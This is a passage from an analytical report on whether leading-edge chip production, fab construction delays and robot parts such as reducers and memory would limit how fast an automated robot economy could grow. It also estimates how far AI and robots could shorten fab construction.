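In the middle column, a three-year delay makes the doubling time four times as long, but the industry still doubles in less than a year and a half because builders start new projects long before earlier ones finish. An industry that doubled every year with a three-year delay would always have seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. SEMI expects chipmaking capacity at 7 nm and below to grow by only 65% in the four years to 2028, compared with the 1,500% growth that doubling every year would produce.

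The equation ties new construction to present capacity, so it gives the wrong answer if investors avoid the slowdown by ordering fabs far enough ahead of demand. It also assumes that the industry is short of capacity from the start, which is not yet true for robots.

It also doesn't allow for changes in the number of chips each robot needs. Suppose chip capacity for robots doubles every three years, about the rate at which ASML's plans would expand the stock of EUV machines, and the wafers needed per robot halve every two years. The number of robots that can be equipped with chips then grows by 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 of a doubling a year, so the fleet can double every 1.2 years. Chip designers and programmers would have to keep halving the wafers needed per robot at that rate, and robot makers would have to avoid using the savings to run larger models.

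### When only the fabs are slow

Most factories in the economy take much less time to build than fabs. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed case that the economy could still double every year. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and data on each industry's equipment to calculate how fast the economy could grow at most if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made.

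Binder's *AI Industrial Takeoff* (2026) calculates how fast an automated economy of 398 industries could grow. The economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran at the level they could sustain in an emergency, and in nine months if they ran nonstop. These results assume average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Binder regards his estimates as conservative because he assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself.

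His robots cost $30,000 and have no computer on board, because their software runs in data centres. He assumes that matching a human brain takes one petaflop per second (a million billion calculations a second), though this estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 100 in either direction. That works out to about four robots per GPU if the robots work around the clock, not far from the limit of seven that Chiam and colleagues found in their test on a newer GPU. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time is just over two years at the hours factories run today.

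One reader of the article objected that doubling leading-edge chip production every year could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can compensate for long lead times.

A modified delay equation can test his reply. Suppose fabs and their machines make up a share s of all capital and take L years to build, while everything else is ready at once. The growth rate g then satisfies g × (1 − s + s × e^(gL)) = k. With k = 0.69 and a three-year delay, the doubling time rises from 1 year to only 1.1 years if fabs are 2% of capital and 1.4 years if they are 10%, compared with 2.4 years if the whole economy has the delay. If fabs remain a small part of the economy, Binder is right that their lead time alone does little to slow steady growth.

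But the economy first has to reach that steady state, with many times more fabs under construction than today. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) models this transition from the present American economy. He measures the economy's size by its energy production, because everything needs energy and the supply is slow to expand. With half of output reinvested, energy production takes 2.6 years to double if there are no construction delays, 4.3 years with a half-year delay and 5.8 years with a one-year delay. The second doubling is faster, taking another 2.6 years in the slowest of these cases. At emergency hours and with no delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

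Binder's delays may be too short for chips. He counts half of a building's construction time because builders use the materials gradually. This fairly measures how long the money is tied up, but an unfinished fab makes no chips, so robot makers have to wait for the full construction time and then for production to ramp up.

The tables also treat an industry's products as interchangeable. In the model, a machinery industry that doubles its output can supply twice as many of any machine, but in reality a maker of ordinary machine tools cannot make Zeiss's mirrors for EUV machines. Binder said in the same discussion that he might be missing a chip bottleneck because the chip industry is grouped into a larger sector, and that he planned to look into it.

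### What would limit assembly

Robot makers will run short of mechanical parts long before they use up the world's chips. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They doubt that this pace is a reliable guide, since the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. In a March forecast reported by Fortune (2026), Bank of America expected shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, a doubling about every 13 months.

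Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in demand to judge how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became very useful. The last column converts their growth rates into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before the surge | Yearly growth during it | Doubling time during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
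| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Production of complex goods has doubled in well under a year, but in wartime, when governments could redirect whole industries. Even then, the rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. American car plants could switch to making tanks and aircraft because the work was similar, but no comparable industry could switch to making leading-edge chips.

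Assembly plants are also quick to build. Denain and Rivière estimate 6 to 9 months in China for a builder with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant there takes only 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space (roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas) and 40,000 construction workers. With k = 2, the delay equation gives a doubling time of about 9 months if plants take 9 months to build, which is half the doubling time with a three-year delay.

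Parts are a tighter limit, and the tightest is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a joint's slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million reducers of the planetary type a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six of them, so current output would be enough for 500,000 robots a year.

The table compares this with other parts, assuming that robot makers could buy the world's entire current supply. The figures for mechanical parts come from Denain and Rivière. The chip figures follow from earlier estimates for a robot with one Thor-sized processor and 128 GB of memory.

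| Part | Humanoids a year that present world supply could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| Rare-earth magnets | About 80 million |
| Small chips now used in cars | About 90 million |
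| Memory | About 310 million |
| 3 and 5 nm processors | About 380 million |
| Batteries | About 1 billion |

The magnet figure is a guess that assumes 3 kilograms per robot and world production of about 250,000 tonnes a year. Motors need magnets, but motor production limits robot output much earlier because few factories make the right kind of motor. The battery figure assumes 2 kilowatt-hours per robot and uses Denain and Rivière's estimate of world production, 2 billion kilowatt-hours. It suggests that a billion robots a year would need far less lithium than ten times world production, the figure Todd passed on in the discussion of his post.

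If humanoid output doubled every year from 90,000 in 2026, it would reach the limit set by reducer supply in about two and a half years. Hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus could triple the number of reducers per robot, so output would reach the limit sooner. But suppliers can expand quickly, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need a cleanroom. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Memory capacity, by contrast, grows by 10–15% a year.

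Memory would eventually become the tighter limit because its supply grows more slowly than that of reducers. Suppose memory capacity grows by 12% a year and robot makers can get a tenth of it. If there are enough reducers for 15 million robots in 2030 and their supply then doubles every year, memory becomes the limit in about 2032, at roughly 60 million robots a year. If robot makers can get 30% of the memory, this happens in about 2034, at around 230 million a year. If they get a tenth of the memory but there are only enough reducers for 5 million robots in 2030, it also happens in about 2034, at nearly 80 million a year.

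These dates assume that demand surges at the end of 2027. A later surge would delay them but have much less effect on the output at which the limits cross. Robots with less memory would raise that output in proportion.

### Whether the scarcest input sets the pace

Economists have a general argument against explosive growth that applies well to chips. When production needs several inputs that cannot replace one another, output can grow only as fast as the scarcest input. In the strictest version, a company with bodies for 100 million robots and processors for 10 million can finish only 10 million. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that growth accelerates in standard growth models once machines replace all labour, but notes that bottlenecks left out of the models could prevent this.

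In practice some substitution is usually possible, and a small amount makes a large difference. A common formula for inputs that can partly replace each other is Y = 1 / (a/C + (1 − a)/M), where Y is output, C is the supply of chips, M is everything else, and a is the share of costs spent on chips. Y, C and M all start at 1. If chips account for 5% of costs and their supply never grows, a tenfold increase in everything else still raises output almost sevenfold. But with a fixed chip supply, output can never rise more than 20-fold (1/a), however much else the economy makes. Near that limit, output can grow only about as fast as the chip supply.

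Binder makes a similar point about work that machines cannot do. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because automation frees everyone else to do that task. Chipmakers can likewise reassign wafers to robots. Humanoid production could double nearly 12 times, from 90,000 a year to 310 million, before it used all the world's memory, though other buyers would outbid robot makers for much of that memory.

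Software can also substitute for hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* relays the scenario's argument that AI progress need not wait for chip factories, because about half of the progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms and AI researchers could keep making gains with the chips they already have. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need chips too. In robotics, Chiam and colleagues cut the computing that one robot model needed about tenfold. Every robot still needs a small computer of its own, however, which limits these savings.

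*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lets users choose how easily AI can replace human work and adds a cost for expanding computing power and other capital quickly. This cost slows growth without imposing a fixed delay, so an investor with enough money can always build faster. That describes an assembly plant reasonably well, but it fits a chip factory less well because raising yields takes time whatever the budget.

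The chip industry's history also gives some reason for caution. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that chipmakers have used better hardware in their own work for decades and have grown faster than the world economy, but their growth has never exploded. However, people still had to design the chips and build the fabs. The history therefore shows that better computers alone were not enough, but not what would happen if machines did the rest of the work.

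Slower adoption could also postpone a chip shortage. One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. He compares robots with Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but are still spreading slowly. Growing from roughly 100,000 humanoids to 100 million takes ten doublings, so even this sceptical forecast implies that the fleet would double every one to two years, faster than memory makers or ASML now plan to expand.

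## Expert judgement on whether AI could shorten fab construction

AI that could run a robot economy might also build fabs faster, which would shorten the delays assumed in the growth models. The most detailed sceptical estimate comes from an engineer who builds AI systems for one of Samsung's American fabs. Even if AI did all computer-based office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were also available, the engineer expects annual growth in capacity at 7 nm and below to rise only from 14% to about 17–18% over the next two to three years. At that rate, capacity would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3.

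### The Samsung engineer's reasons

Machine supply is one reason for the low figure. According to the engineer, ASML takes four to five months to assemble an EUV machine, or seven to nine including setup in the customer's fab. Better planning would not speed up mirror grinding or the testing of finished machines, and ASML's suppliers would also have to expand.

Learning to make chips reliably also takes physical trials. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and sensors sometimes miss the signal that would explain it. Some faults appear only once a fab is running a thousand wafers a day. The engineer, who works on yield, therefore doubts that simulation could replace test wafers. Other steps also take a fixed amount of time. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some machines must run for weeks or months before certain faults appear.

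Robots add little in this estimate because leading-edge fabs already run almost automatically, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. New technicians can start after 8 to 10 weeks of training, and the engineer guesses that perfectly reliable robots would raise output by less than 1%. These reasons apply to running a fab, and robots could help much more with building one, because construction takes thousands of people and inexperienced crews seem to have delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab.

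The engineer lists five things that would change this view:

- simulations that predict yield without test wafers
- a rise in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a replacement for EUV that toolmakers could produce quickly in large numbers
- past cases in which automation removed the need for trial and error in a complex physical process.

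ASML's output is the easiest of these to check. ASML plans to make about 110 machines in 2028, well short of 200, but that would still expand the stock of machines by about 25% a year. Wafer capacity will grow more slowly, because each wafer needs more EUV passes than before. Still, firm orders from AI companies may raise growth as much as the engineer expects superhuman office work to. Concrete matters less, since builders can use steel frames or sections cast elsewhere.

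The estimate has obvious weaknesses. The engineer calls it a guess and made it by adding 20–30% to the current growth rate rather than by working out the effect of each constraint. The engineer also relied heavily on an AI model for the research and writing, and the text gives ASML's output as 65 EUV machines a year in one place, which is correct, and 65 a quarter in another.

The time horizon is a bigger problem, because the engineer asks what AI would do to chip production over the next decade but answers for only two to three years. A new fab takes longer than that to reach full output, so hardly any fabs started with AI's help could matter in that period. The estimate is reasonable for the first few years after such AI arrives, but it is of little use for later years, when a robot industry would need most of its chips.

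### What AI has done in fabs so far

Chipmakers used AI long before they sold chips for it. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, lists lithography, fault diagnosis, yield and scheduling among the earliest uses, and describes systems that acted with little human intervention by the late 1980s, though they helped to run fabs rather than build them.

The most specific figures for newer systems come from McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI*.

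| Use of AI | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Scheduling the construction of one North American fab | Two months saved (10%), costs down 12% |
| Checking machines after a failure | Downtime cut by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure |
| Automating work on the factory floor | 3–5% more output from each machine |
| Answering technicians' questions | Up to 20% of their time freed |
| Reviewing changes to the process | Approval up to 20% faster |

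The scheduling system compared many possible sequences of work, allowing for space, labour, cranes and deliveries, and found more than 90 improvements. A saving of two months, or 10%, implies an original schedule of about 20 months. Reviews of process changes usually take 9 to 12 months, so a 20% cut would save about two months. McKinsey sells such advice and presents most of its figures as typical or maximum effects, so the figures are more likely to be too high than too low for an average fab.

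The figures for downtime and output are at least consistent with each other. Patel says EUV machines run about 90% of the time. If AI cut their downtime by 30%, they would run about 3% longer, which matches the bottom of McKinsey's range for extra output. Eliminating downtime entirely would increase running time by only about 11%.

Other accounts are less precise. According to Blyler, a fab manager at the chipmaker Analog Devices said generative AI helps sort defects and predict when machines need maintenance. *AI Is Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward* reports that industry leaders at a 2026 lithography conference said AI-based process control was becoming central to chip production.

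*TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that TSMC is preparing a kit of AI agents for chip design that draw on its manufacturing expertise. The kit is meant to speed up chip development, but there are no measured results yet. Faster design would not open a fab any sooner, but it could help a robot maker redesign its processor for whichever node had spare wafers. Such a redesign now takes more than a year.

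### How short each stage could be

**Permits and design** take 6 to 12 months on an ordinary project and much longer on a difficult one. South Korea plans to open new fabs at least two years early by speeding up approvals and infrastructure (Wang, *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*, 2026). Samsung already aims to start its first fab in the Yongin cluster in 2029, one to two years ahead of its earlier plan (The Korea Times, *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant*, 2026). These speedups depend on government decisions. AI could draft designs and applications in days, but people would still have to approve them, and landowners would still have to agree to sell. *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks* (Ko, 2026) describes disputes over compensation just as work on Samsung's site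 was due to begin. It seems possible to finish permits and design in one to two months on land that a city has already zoned, with a design copied from an earlier fab.

A fab's building, pipework and cleanroom would take 18 to 30 months if built one after another, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* points out that builders already overlap them. Better planning can therefore save less time, and McKinsey's figure of 10% is believable. Adding labour could save more time. Ten thousand robots, each working 600 hours a month, could finish the roughly 35 million hours of work on a large fab in about six months.

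In practice they would get in each other's way, and some jobs have to wait for others. SK Hynix is stacking three production floors in its first Yongin fab (Han 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). This saves land, but the upper floors can't be built before the lower ones. Builders can't skip the cleanroom either. Patel says a fab replaces all its air every three seconds, and he flatly rejects Musk's idea that a fab could be dirty. Six to nine months is a reasonable minimum for construction.

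Chipmakers order scarce manufacturing machines 18 to 24 months ahead. One favoured project could avoid this wait by taking machines that ASML had promised to another buyer, but the industry as a whole could not. Faster construction would therefore let individual fabs open sooner, but it would not raise total capacity for long unless toolmakers also expanded.

**Installation.** The engineer's figures imply that setting up an EUV machine in a fab takes two to five months. Much of that time goes to alignment and testing. The parts that hold the wafer and the pattern accelerate at about 9 g, yet successive layers on the chip must line up to within about 3 nm. Extra crews could install more machines at once, but each machine would still need its own tests. Three to four months might be enough for a first set of machines.

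Fabs could speed up test runs by giving them priority, as they already do for urgent batches. Wafers normally spend three or four months in the fab, much of it waiting. If a test batch needed half a day for each of its 80 layers, it would take 40 days, so two batches run one after the other would take just under three months. Two batches might be enough to copy a process that already works elsewhere.

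The engineer allows one to two years for this work on a new leading-edge process, or three to six runs of four months each. If analysis took two weeks of each run, AI that did it ten times faster would shorten the run by only about 10%. Better-designed experiments could save much more time by reducing the number of runs. Halving the number would save six months to a year.

**Reliability tests.** Engineers speed up ageing by heating the chips. In the usual formula, a test ages a chip faster than normal use by a factor of

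e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

where T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy it takes to trigger the failure. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a common test of 1,000 hours at 125 °C represents about nine years of use at 55 °C. At 150 °C the same ageing would take about 300 hours, or less than two weeks. But a hotter test can also cause failures that would never happen in use, so customers might not accept it. With time to package the samples, one to two months is a fair minimum.

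**The ramp.** If the remaining machines arrived together and the process was already well understood, the ramp might take only four to nine months.

| Stage | Usual time (months) | Plausible minimum (months) | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 6–12 | 1–2 | Official approval |
| Building, pipework and cleanroom | 18–30 | 6–9 | Order of work, crowding |
| First machines installed | 6–15, with qualification | 3–4 | Alignment and testing |
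| Test runs | 3–4 per run | 3–4 for two runs | More than a thousand process steps |
| Reliability tests | 1½ or more | 1–2 | Speed at which chips age |
| Ramp to full output | 12–24 | 4–9 | Remaining machines, yield |

The minimum times add up to 14 to 21 months between the decision to build and volume production. TSMC moved machines into its first Kumamoto fab before the building was finished, and overlaps like that might save another two or three months. A plausible shortest time is therefore about 12 to 18 months to volume production and 16 to 27 months to full output.

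This estimate rests on a judgement about each stage. It applies to a single phase that copies a working process on prepared land, with its machines already reserved. TSMC's current schedule of 15 to 20 months in Tainan falls partly within the range for volume production, though some of the work there probably came before the announcement. At best, AI and robots might halve the three to five years that a fab now takes to reach full output. A robot fleet that doubled every year would grow 2.5- to 5-fold in the shorter time, compared with 8- to 32-fold in three to five years.

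### The case for larger savings

Optimists base their case on how much work AI could put into the problem. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines chips that cost about $2 an hour to run and do the work of a human professional, earning $20 or even $200 an hour. Investment in chip production would rise to trillions of dollars, and AI companies would use hundreds of millions of AI workers to speed up production. Income from the extra chips would then fund the production of more.

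The Samsung engineer's estimate leaves out most of this investment. ASML's response to AI orders suggests that money and firm demand matter. Money could also let a company try ten versions of a process at once, if it had the machines to spare. Experts mainly disagree about how far such effort can replace machines and test wafers, and nobody has good evidence on that.

Taiwanese builders finish fabs nine months faster than American ones, probably mostly because of experience and staffing, which supports the optimists to some extent. AI that guided new crews through each installation could plausibly spread Taiwanese practice much faster than training does. That would bring other countries' construction times closer to Taiwan's, but not below them.

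### More chips from the same machines

Superhuman engineers could also get more chips from existing fabs without new construction. Three improvements have fairly clear limits. Ending all downtime would add 11% to a machine's output. Cutting EUV passes per wafer from 20 to 15 would let each EUV machine handle a third more wafers. Perfect yield would give 1.5 times as many Thor-sized processors as a good line produces now. Together, they would multiply output by about 2.2, if the fab's other machines could keep up. A fleet that doubled every year would use up that gain in about 14 months.

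Faster machines would add to this. Patel says the price of an EUV machine is rising from $150 million for early models to about $400 million by 2028, while its capabilities have more than doubled, especially its speed and how accurately it lines up layers. AI might speed up such improvements, including upgrades to machines already in fabs.

Better designs also reduce the number of chips needed. Patel estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell processors run some large language models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper processors, though both use the same process node. The gain per wafer is smaller, because each Blackwell processor contains two large chips instead of one. The speedup also comes partly from faster links between processors, which matter less to a robot with only one. The tenfold saving that Chiam and colleagues got by changing how one model runs is better evidence for robots,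 and such a software change can reach a whole fleet in weeks.

### Replacing EUV

A replacement for EUV would make the biggest difference. Some companies are developing particle accelerators that would produce light at EUV's 13.5 nm wavelength, or X-rays at about 7 nm, which could print finer patterns. Patel thinks these accelerators could disrupt the industry, but that a simpler replacement is unlikely, such as a machine that draws patterns directly on the wafer without a mask (the stencil that holds the pattern).

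Chinese researchers have outlined another approach, which would make chips below 3 nm with older deep ultraviolet machines, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). Chinese fabs already make 7 nm chips this way, by splitting a fine pattern across several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and can be misaligned with the others, so the cost rises and the yield tends to fall. The method would also shift demand to immersion machines, of which ASML can make only about 130 in 2026.

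ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. A replacement might take about as long. If AI halved that time, a method that first worked in a laboratory in 2027 would reach mass production around 2030. Toolmakers would then have to build hundreds of the new machines, so a replacement is unlikely to affect robot numbers before the early 2030s.

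### How far to trust the experts

Nobody has seen superhuman AI build a fab, so no expert has a record of forecasting it. The engineer is 70–80% confident about the present bottlenecks but much less confident about what AI could do. Experts are most reliable on how long a wafer run, an alignment or a reliability test takes, because they have watched these many times and others can check their figures. They know much less about how many runs a far better engineer would need, or whether a different process could avoid those runs.

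Industry insiders have also been slow to recognise smaller changes. Patel says chip companies kept telling his firm that its forecasts of AI demand were far too high, even after earlier forecasts had come true. His own forecast of ASML's output was out of date within four months. He says the uncertainty by 2035 is so large that it is hard to make any estimate.

People who promise speed also have a poor record. Fortune (2026) noted in March that Musk had no background in making chips and a history of over-promising. Jon Peddie Research said small-batch production of Tesla's AI5 processor would start at Terafab's research fab in late 2026 or early 2027. By October, the companies expected the fab's first test chip no earlier than about May 2027.
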